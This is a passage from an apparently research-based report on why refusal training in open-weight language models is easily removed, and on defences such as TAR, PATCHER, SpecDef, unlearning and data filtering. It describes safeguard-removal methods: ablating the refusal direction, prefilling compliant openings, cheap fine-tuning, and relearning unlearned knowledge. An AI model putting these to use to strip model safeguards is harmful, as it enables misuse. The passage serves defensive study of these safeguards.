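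A model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can also survive fine-tuning that weakens its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after chat models were fine-tuned on harmless data, researchers could still tell whether a request was harmful from a simple weighted sum of a model's internal activity, even where refusals had weakened. *Fool's Gold* also cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals by breaking the link between detecting harm and declining, without making the model unable to detect harm.

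That link seems to occupy a small part of the model. As a language model processes text, its internal activity takes the form of long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young describes experiments on 13 chat models in which researchers found a single direction in this space by taking the difference between the average point for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones. Pushing the activity along that direction made the models refuse, and removing the direction suppressed refusals. These results are evidence that the direction affects refusal rather than just correlating with it.

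Young also reviews work estimating that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, and that these are separate from the weights needed for ordinary usefulness. That would explain why removing refusal can do so little damage to a model's general ability. It also fits the success of low-rank adaptation, because if refusal depends on few directions, a change limited to a few directions is enough to remove it.

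Researchers disagree about how far the single-direction account holds for newer models. *Fool's Gold* cites analyses in which refusal takes up several dimensions, with different components for different kinds of harm. Young considers the evidence mixed, partly because one team found several distinct refusal directions and adjusting each had nearly the same effect. Some edits could be less effective because refusal is spread over more dimensions, or because later parts of a network partly compensate for an edit to an earlier part. Young did not measure which of these explained the results. Even several dimensions would be a small fraction of the thousands that an edit could target.

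Refusal also acts mostly on the first words of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

*p*(answer) = *p*(first token) × *p*(second token, given the first) × *p*(third token, given the first two) × …

Every factor also depends on the request. Suppose refusal training reduces compliant openings to one in 500 attempts but hardly affects what follows, so that after such an opening the model still gives the harmful answer 95% of the time. Someone who asks directly then gets a harmful answer on about 0.2% of attempts, but someone who can make the answer start with a compliant opening gets one on 95%.

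Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to this pattern in tests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they supplied the opening of its answer. Llama 2-Chat fits less well. The original models still refused 35–55% of the time when Lermen and colleagues used a similar trick, so some refusals must depend on later parts of the answer or on the request itself.

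This evidence is also indirect about fine-tuning. It shows that the later words of an answer do little to stop harm once the opening has gone wrong, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning works by changing the opening. Still, if refusal is largely a habit about how to begin, a few examples of beginning differently could weaken it considerably. That would help explain how Qi and colleagues had such a large effect on Llama 2-Chat with ten examples, which changed its weights in only five small steps. They concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

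### The price of removal and the price of the model

Lermen and colleagues describe fine-tuning as orders of magnitude cheaper than creating a model from scratch. Meta reported about 6.4 million GPU-hours of pretraining for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which would cost nearly $13 million at $2 an hour, before counting staff, data and failed experiments. Removing its refusals took 45 minutes on one GPU, less than a millionth of the GPU time used for pretraining.

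Even the well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined could not have trained a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. Publishing the weights therefore gives attackers a model they could not have built themselves, and refusal training adds very little to what they must spend to use it.

But removing refusals only gives an attacker access to abilities the model already had. Young cites a test in which an edit of this kind raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removable refusals may therefore not matter much for a weak model, which could do little harm even without them, but they are a serious problem for a model that could give substantial help with a biological attack. An outsider can't tell from the refusal rate which kind of model a developer has released.

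### Casual misuse and accidents

A developer can accept all of this and still defend refusal training, because many people will run the model as they downloaded it, and for them the refusals may work well. Kimi K3.1 Pro turned down almost every direct request in its test, and so did Llama 2-Chat. Someone who asks late at night for help harassing an ex-partner may lose interest after a refusal. A school that builds a homework assistant on an open-weight model gets reasonable behaviour without having to work out what the assistant should decline.

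Because of these benefits, a developer that left out refusal training would release a worse product. The benefits also vary a lot between models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, seldom refused AISI's hacking tasks.

The defence is weakest for the severe harms that most of the pledges are about. Someone might send a threatening message on impulse, but a biological attack takes planning, materials and persistence. Somebody prepared to spend months on one is unlikely to give up over a few dollars of computing time. Lack of skill is not much of an obstacle either, because copies of many models with the refusal training removed already circulate. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 such copies. A refusal may still put off a few people, but it is hard to know how many because nobody records what happens on private machines.

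Refusal training does more to prevent accidents, at least until someone customises the model. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports results for seven chat models fine-tuned on several kinds of harmless data, mostly with low-rank adaptation, in runs repeated from different random starting points. One widely used set of general instructions weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Data for a single narrow task usually had little effect, but a set of school mathematics problems raised one model's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. Fine-tuning all the weights weakened refusals more than low-rank adaptation did, and left models complying with 41–84% of harmful requests.

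Chance also affected the results. Runs with the same model and data usually ended within a few points of each other, but some differed by as much as 26. A company that finds refusals intact in one customised version therefore can't assume that the next version will be safe, even if it makes no deliberate changes.

Counting refusals can also miss part of the damage. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning several models on harmless data could make the answers they did give more toxic. This happened even with GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that still refused many of the requests. One fine-tuned version produced a death threat about voting, which the researchers did not see from the original.

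Honest users can repair some of this damage. When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of refusals into one of their harmless datasets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model back into the weights of the customised one. Both repairs depend on a user who knows that the model's refusals have weakened and wants to restore them.

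Customisation is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model, so a developer should expect many honest users to weaken its refusals. The refusal rate measured at release applies only to people who use the model unmodified. A developer that wants credit for preventing accidents should therefore also report how the model behaves after ordinary fine-tuning, and warn customers to test their own versions.

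## Training refusals that resist fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training does not account for how further training will change the weights. Researchers have tried to fix this by simulating attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. After many rounds, the refusals should be harder to remove by fine-tuning.

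Research on defences against malicious fine-tuning has grown quickly. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of them, twelve from 2025 or later. All of them try to make harmful fine-tuning either fail or ruin the model, some by simulating an attacker.

### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a detailed version of the simulated-attacker idea. TAR trains a model using losses and their gradients. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model is from what its trainer wants. The *gradient* of a loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, so a training step lowers the loss by moving every weight slightly against its gradient.

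The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, which does not need to resist tampering. One round of TAR then goes as follows:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
2. At several points along that attack, measure how well the safeguard still works, and compute the gradient of that measure.
3. Throw the attacked copy away and return to the current weights.
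4. Measure how well the current weights handle ordinary text, and compute that gradient too.
5. Move the current weights against a weighted sum of the two gradients.

Steps 1 and 2 form the inner loop, which simulates attacks. The outer loop repeats the whole round, 750 times for some safeguards and 100 times for refusals. Written as one objective, the developer looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

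*λ* · E[*T*(*A*(*θ*))] + *μ* · *K*(*θ*)

Here *A* is a simulated attack and *A*(*θ*) is the set of weights it produces from *θ*. *T* is the tamper-resistance loss, computed on the attacked weights, and is low if the safeguard still works. E means the average over the attacks in the developer's collection. *K* is the loss for keeping ordinary ability, computed on the weights that the developer will actually release. *λ* and *μ* set how much each part counts.

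Tamirisa and colleagues define *K* as the sum of two terms. The first is the usual error in predicting the next token of harmless text. The second is ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖², the squared distance between the model's internal activity on a text *x* and its activity on the same text before TAR began. This second term discourages changes to how the model processes ordinary text.

The choice of *T* depends on the safeguard. For refusals, *T* falls as the attacked model more strongly prefers a refusal to a harmful answer to the same request. For a safeguard that restricts dangerous knowledge, *T* is the negative of the entropy. The entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of every possible next token, and it is highest when the model gives all tokens the same probability, which amounts to guessing at random.

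Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising entropy eventually kept the attacker's prediction error high throughout the simulated attack. When they instead maximised the error directly, it rose sharply for the first few steps but stayed low later, so the attacker recovered quickly.

TAR also approximates the gradient. It treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient measured at the attacked weights directly to the starting weights. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how a small change in the starting weights alters every later step of the attack, which takes a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights.

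### One update on a model with two weights

A toy model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows what this does. It answers ordinary questions with the number *a*, and the correct answer is 1. It answers harmful requests with the product *ab*, where 1 is full help and 0 or less is a refusal. The weight *a* stands for general knowledge that both kinds of answer need. The model starts at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it answers ordinary questions correctly and refuses harmful requests.

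The attacker wants *ab* to equal 1, so lowers the loss ½(1 − *ab*)². At the starting weights, the gradient is 0 for *a* and −1 for *b*. One attack step of size 0.5 leaves *a* unchanged and raises *b* to 0.5, which raises the harmful answer from 0 to 0.5.

The developer now uses *T* = ½(*ab*)², which is low if the attacked model still refuses. At the attacked weights its gradient is 0.25 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. The loss for ordinary ability, *K* = ½(1 − *a*)², has a gradient of zero because *a* is still 1. With *λ* and *μ* both equal to 1 and a step size of 0.4, the developer moves the *starting* weights to

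*a* = 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9
*b* = 0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2

The table follows the attacker through the same attack on the new weights, and then through one step more.

| Weights | *a* (ordinary answer) | *b* | *ab* (harmful answer) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, after one attack step | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the TAR update | 0.9 | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Updated, after one attack step | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
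| Updated, after two attack steps | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The update roughly halved what one attack step achieves. It also made the model worse at ordinary questions, because the easiest way to hinder the attack was partly to weaken the knowledge that both answers share. In the next round, *K* will push *a* back towards 1 while *T* pushes it down. An attacker who takes two steps against the updated model does slightly better than one who takes a single step against the original, so the defence adds only about one step to the attack. Real models have far more room to separate harmful from useful behaviour than two weights allow, but TAR's published results show the same two drawbacks.

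### What TAR achieved

The main experiments used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Most of them tested *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous expertise indirectly, with multiple-choice questions. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the other two, by default for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and blind guessing gives 25%.

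| Restricted subject | Other subjects, before and after TAR | Restricted subject, no defence | Best alternative defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity | 67.3 → 54.7 | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 → 56.5 | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 → 60.7 | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 |

These are large improvements over earlier methods, but the model's scores on all other knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 points. A company would find it hard to accept a loss that large in a model that has to compete with others.

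The averages also hide some failures. In biosecurity, eight of the 26 attacks brought accuracy back above 40%. The two that used low-rank adaptation reached 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. TAR had simulated only attacks that trained all the weights. This gap is a problem for developers because an attacker with little money would probably try low-rank adaptation first.

Simulating an additional type of attack during training can help. When Tamirisa and colleagues added one that had beaten earlier versions of TAR, accuracy after attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But the developer has to choose which attacks to simulate before release, and an attacker can later use one that was left out.

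The results were much weaker for refusals. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to 72.5% of test requests and the TAR version to 63.9%. (The paper's text gives 61.7% for TAR, but its tables give 63.9%.) Before any tampering, the TAR version gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary model, at 31.4% against 14.7%. Its conversation score, on a scale of 1 to 10, was also lower, at 6.3 against 8.1. A developer that used this version would give every user a worse model with weaker refusals, and would gain modest protection against tampering.

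A developer can raise the weighting *λ* to make a model more resistant, but the model loses a lot of ability for the resistance it gains. For biosecurity, raising *λ* from 1 to 4 cut accuracy after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, and ability in other subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%. Training took eight high-end GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the cost of scaling to larger models as a limitation.

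### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had tested 28 attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some 5,000. In the published version, they changed the claim to "hundreds of steps". They also called tamper resistance "a tractable problem" in the early abstract, but wrote in the published one that progress on it is possible.

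The change followed a problem in the tests. Fine-tuning uses its examples in a random order, but a software bug limited the test attacks to orders already used in TAR's own training. After Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the bug, resistance was still consistent for 500 steps, but the result of a 1,000-step attack varied with the order of the examples. They also found that the ordinary text used to preserve the model's abilities had contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. Outside researchers had pointed out both weaknesses.

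The corrected claim is still impressive in one way, because TAR simulated attacks of only 64 steps during training, and the resulting models resisted many attacks about eight times as long. In a further experiment, simulating longer attacks made the resistance last longer. But a few hundred steps is a small obstacle to an attacker, who can leave a computer running for many more. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can realistically hope only to make this sufficiently difficult.

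### Disrupting the model's internal representations

Other defences work on the internal activity through which a model represents a harmful request. One of them, RepNoise, tries to leave an attacker with nothing useful to build on. In the form that Zloczower and colleagues give, the developer minimises

*S* + *C* − *βH* + *γN*

where *S* is the model's error in producing refusals, *C* is its error on ordinary tasks and *H* is its error in predicting harmful answers. The minus sign means that training rewards a *larger* error on harmful answers. *N* measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful material is from random noise, and *β* and *γ* are weights. If that activity is close to noise, the gradient from harmful examples should contain little information about which way to move.

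A second method, Vaccine, leaves the information in place and is meant to make refusals harder to remove. The developer trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations, hoping the refusals will also survive the disturbance that fine-tuning causes. A third method, representation rerouting, pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their original direction.

These methods can leave a model's abilities largely intact, but disrupting representations has not given much protection against fine-tuning. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparisons, representation rerouting barely affected Llama 3's conversational ability (8.0 against 8.1). It cut harmful answers to 1.4% before tampering, but the figure rose to 84.8% afterwards, higher than for ordinary refusal training. With RepNoise, a smaller Llama 2 model went from 18.8% to 74.5%. These figures come from the developers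 of TAR, a competing method, though TAR's own refusals did not perform very well either.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful gradients more directly. They insert a layer that suppresses or blocks gradients from examples whose internal activity falls within a protected region. The layer is cubic, and it can suppress gradients because the slope of *x*³, which is 3*x*², is close to zero when *x* is. A second component restores the model's normal outputs. Most of the weights remain trainable, so a customer can in principle still adapt the model.

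Huang and colleagues assume that the developer releases a "partially protected" model, in which a small part that matters for safety stays as the developer made it. With an ordinary download, the user can change every part. The result may therefore help a developer that keeps control of one component, but it doesn't apply to a developer that posts all the weights.

A related group of methods accepts that an attacker may succeed in teaching the model harmful answers and tries to ruin the model in the process. Zloczower and colleagues describe three of them:

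- CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.
- SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradient for harmful answers opposes the gradient for general ability, which means that improving one damages the other.
- SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that an attacker who trains this habit away should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

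An attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer reason. But this protection depends on a link between compliance and lost ability that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can change that link. When Zloczower and colleagues kept attacking six defences, including CTRAP and SDD, all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the developer would have released, though some attacked models had also lost ability.

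### Simulating longer attacks

If training against longer attacks helps TAR resist longer attacks, a natural improvement is to simulate much longer ones. This takes a lot of computation, because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a June paper whose main authors are at Tsinghua University, introduces PATCHER, a method that reduces the computation by using each attack many times.

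PATCHER first attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, *δ*. It then trains the original for 1,000 steps to minimise

*α* · *L*(*θ* + *δ*) + (1 − *α*) · *L*(*θ*)

where *L* is the error in giving safe answers and *α*, set to 0.5, divides the effort between the two terms. The first term asks the model to stay safe with the attack's change added on top, and the second asks it to be safe as released. After 1,000 steps the developer runs a new attack and repeats the process, fifteen times in all.

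*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* derives an upper limit on how far the developer's gradient can be from the ideal one. Part of that limit grows with the length of the real attack, and part with the gap between the real and simulated attacks. Simulating longer attacks closes the gap. Reusing *δ* adds only a small error, as long as the developer doesn't reuse it for too long.

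The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion weights. The attack fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on a mix of harmful examples and school mathematics problems. Afterwards, a model with plain refusal training gave harmful answers to 56%, 39% and 59% of requests on three test sets. The PATCHER model gave them to 18%, 18% and 27%, and it learned the mathematics about as well. This is a much larger effect on refusals than the TAR paper reported for its method.

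PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attack used harmful examples from collections other than the one used in its training. With the least favourable collection, 71% of answers on the first test set were harmful, against 76% for plain refusal training. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and simulating more than about 300 steps brought diminishing returns. Since an attacker can easily choose different or larger data, the 18% figure is closer to a best case than to what a developer should promise.

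The paper also compares the training time of several methods with that of plain refusal training, which takes an hour. Booster, listed in the table, is a defence that simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning.

| Method | Time (hours) | GPU memory (gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain refusal training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
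| PATCHER, attack and defence in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

Refusal training is a small part of the cost of making a model, so a large company should be able to afford to double or triple it. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for not trying such a defence. A better one is that the largest model in the PATCHER experiments had 8 billion weights, and the results may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

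### Making harmful training slow

Some defences slow a fine-tuning attack by forcing each training step to be tiny. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study how much protection these defences can provide.

By a standard result, training needs about (*Ld*/*ε*)² steps in the worst case. *L* is the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change. *d* is the distance from the starting weights to the weights the trainer is looking for, and *ε* is how flat the slope must become before training counts as finished. Increasing *d* is not promising, because a pretrained model is already close to being able to do most tasks. Dead ends in the loss are rare and training can escape them, so trapping the attacker in one is not promising either. The remaining option is to increase *L*. Where the loss curves sharply,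 a large step overshoots and raises the loss, so the attacker has to take small ones.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing the model's outputs. Suppose a model's output is the product *uv* of two weights and the loss is half the squared error. With *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, the output is 1 and the curvature in the direction of *u* is *v*² = 1. With *u* = 0.01 and *v* = 100, the output is still 1, but the curvature is 10,000, so the largest safe step for *u* is 10,000 times smaller. SpecDef, which Rosati and colleagues propose, similarly stretches a few of a language model's matrices by a large factor and adds layers that cancel the stretching.

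Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds, and the defence changed an 8-billion-weight Llama model's scores on general tests by no more than about one point. With a large enough factor, fine-tuning broke the model at every step size the researchers tried. The defence could fail when the factor was too small, and in some cases training became faster.

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker who understands this defence can restore fast training by making the model larger. Making the model *k* times as large lets the attacker reduce the stretching factor to its *k*th root. Doubling the model's size reduces a factor of 10,000 to 100, and quadrupling it reduces the factor to 10. The developer can respond with a larger factor, but the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of that factor.

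Rosati and colleagues argue that the theorem's assumptions about the network hold for standard designs. Under those assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, so the theorem covers a broad class of defences. The researchers conclude that stronger protection will need methods that do something other than slow training down. They also say that SpecDef is not secure against an informed attacker, and suggest that methods like it are more useful for preventing accidental misuse.

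Another problem with that suggestion is that SpecDef slows training on *all* data. A bank that downloads the model to train it on its own loan documents has to undo the defence first, just as a criminal does.

### Blocking harmful learning without blocking useful learning

Casper and colleagues treat wide adaptation as central to the benefits of open models, so a defence that prevents all fine-tuning removes much of the reason for releasing the model. The developer needs weights that others can fine-tune for useful purposes but not for harmful ones, even though both kinds of training use the same procedure and the developer controls neither.

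How far the two can come apart depends on their gradients. Suppose an honest user takes one small training step of size *η* on useful data. To a first approximation, the harmful loss, which is the model's error in producing harmful answers, changes by

−*η* · (*g*ᵤ · *g*ₕ)

where *g*ᵤ is the gradient for the useful data, *g*ₕ is the gradient for harmful answers, and the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is zero, useful training leaves harmful ability alone. If it is positive, the two kinds of training pull the same way, and the honest user makes harmful answers more likely without trying to. The same sum governs the reverse case, so a defence that makes the direction *g*ₕ hard to follow will also get in the way of *g*ᵤ.

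Fine-tuning on subjects far from the restricted one should cause little trouble, and there is some evidence for this. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biosecurity-protected model on economics, its accuracy in economics rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its accuracy on the restricted questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But economics is an easy case because it is so far from biology. TAR's training used general material on cell biology as part of its stand-in for dangerous biology, and a university laboratory or a vaccine company would want to train on that same kind of material.

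The TAR paper acknowledges a related risk. When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model had usually also become bad at everything else. That suits the developer if the person fine-tuning is an attacker, but an honest user whose data overlaps with the restricted subject could also end up with a broken model. Methods that deliberately make a model destroy itself seem likely to carry the same risk.

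Refusals are a more hopeful case than knowledge, because a company that adapts a model to its own work rarely needs the model to help with crimes. Some companies are exceptions, such as one that has to show a model thousands of threats to train it to recognise them. PATCHER's model learned mathematics and kept most of its refusals even when harmful examples were mixed into the training data. However, Qi and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken refusals.

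A developer that cites one of these defences to support a pledge should therefore report how long and varied an attack the refusals survived in the model it released. It should also report whether customers can still fine-tune that model on subjects close to the ones it blocks, because successful fine-tuning on economics is little evidence that fine-tuning on biology will work.

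## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Even when refusals are harder to remove, the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, where an attacker can reach it. An attacker gets much less from a model that never had the knowledge or has really lost it. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, which is called data filtering. Unlearning costs far less, but brief further training has repeatedly reversed it. Filtered models usually resist such training for longer, though estimates of how much longer vary widely.

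### Unlearning with RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 4,157 four-option questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. The experts who wrote them asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier step in the same line of research, to avoid publishing instructions for attackers. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair stand-in for the withheld ones.

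A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model can know the facts but be unable to combine them into a workable plan.

The benchmark came with an unlearning method, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer collects text *x* on the restricted subject and ordinary text *y*, then trains the model to minimise

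‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* · ‖*h*(*y*) − *h*₀(*y*)‖²

Here *h* is the internal activity at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the activity at the same layer of the original model. *u* is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push along it, and *α* sets how much the ordinary text counts. The first term pushes the activity on dangerous text towards a meaningless point, so later layers get little usable information. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to the original model's, and TAR uses a penalty of the same form.

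The version Li and colleagues describe, called CUT, replaces the random direction with one meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject. It lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, and its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. But the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the targets. An automated search found a jailbreak for a larger model within 50 steps before unlearning, but found none in 2,500 steps afterwards.

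Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose providers can apply it just before serving a model to customers. Developers who release open weights also need the effect to survive fine-tuning.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares RMU with refusal training on the same subjects, using the same 7-billion-weight model. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions the model answered correctly. When a model refused, the researchers counted the option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

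| State of the model | RMU | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any safeguard | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| With the safeguard | 29.9 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on 5 examples from the restricted subject | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside it | 61.6 | 57.0 |

The ten examples in the last row did not contain the facts in the questions, so they could not have taught the model the answers. The answers must have stayed in the weights, and fine-tuning only made them accessible again. Łucki and colleagues also restored the full score by altering the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing any weights. On this test, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training.

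Other experiments recovered facts that were not in the fine-tuning data. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers split the unlearned text into two parts and retrained the model on one. The model could then produce key terms that appeared only in the other. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that one kind of adjustment to a model's internal activity, derived from questions in one language, recovered unlearned knowledge in others. The researchers conclude that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

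It is less clear how unrelated the fine-tuning data can be and still restore the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few examples related to the restricted subject restored it fully, and fine-tuning on biology even brought back knowledge of hacking, but irrelevant examples did not help. This matters little to attackers, who can usually find something related, but more to honest customers, who might restore a model's dangerous knowledge by accident if unrelated data were enough.

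### Suppressed and erased knowledge

Testing a model's answers cannot show whether unlearning has erased knowledge or only suppressed it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated this with two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text, so it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

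They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. Both students had the same imitation training, so the difference in speed must come from what was already in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer that reports a low WMDP score should therefore also report how quickly its model relearns the subject.

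### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

The Korean experiment also suggests a way to make unlearning last. *Distillation* means training one model to reproduce another's output probabilities, and companies already use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. If the developer applies unlearning first and then distils the result into a fresh network, the new network copies the visible behaviour but not the hidden knowledge. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, the copy resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

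Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They replaced its weights *θ* with

*θ′* = (1 − *m*) · *θ* + *m* · *b* · *N*

where *N* is random noise, *b* sets its strength, and *m* runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the original left). They then repaired the copy by distillation. More damage meant a longer repair and slower relearning. At its strongest setting the method matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

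Those results come from small models that were trained to forget Korean or multiplication. On a 2-billion-weight Google model and the WMDP subjects, the method still slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the short repair, which used a tiny fraction of the text in the model's original training. That explanation is plausible, and a developer with the full training data could test it. A company that already plans to distil a model could add unlearning beforehand with little extra computation.

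### Confining a subject to removable weights

Another approach is to decide during training where the dangerous knowledge will go. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of it. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in each layer for the restricted subject, and then trains as follows:

- On text labelled as restricted, only the reserved weights change.
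- On text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, training proceeds normally.

Afterwards the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the restricted subject, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, or 20% of it, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as one trained normally on one million Spanish tokens. Once the model starts storing Spanish in the reserved weights, what it learns from unlabelled Spanish seems to end up there too.

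They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn it, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed 50. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5–6%.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language. A single training run allowed any combination of modules to be kept or removed, with results close to those of models trained separately on filtered data. But their fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the removed knowledge.

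These methods require the developer to plan before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead proposes a method for finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The developer adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and removes them before delivery. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the module or expert first, because users could turn it back on if it were only disabled.

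### Deep Ignorance

Filtering the training data is simpler in principle. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the filtered models to know little about the biology in WMDP but otherwise be normal.

The filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the restricted subjects. Around 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look. A small classifier can then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the training compute.

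The researchers tried two strengths of filter. The strong filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of the documents.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but much worse on biology questions from WMDP. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance.

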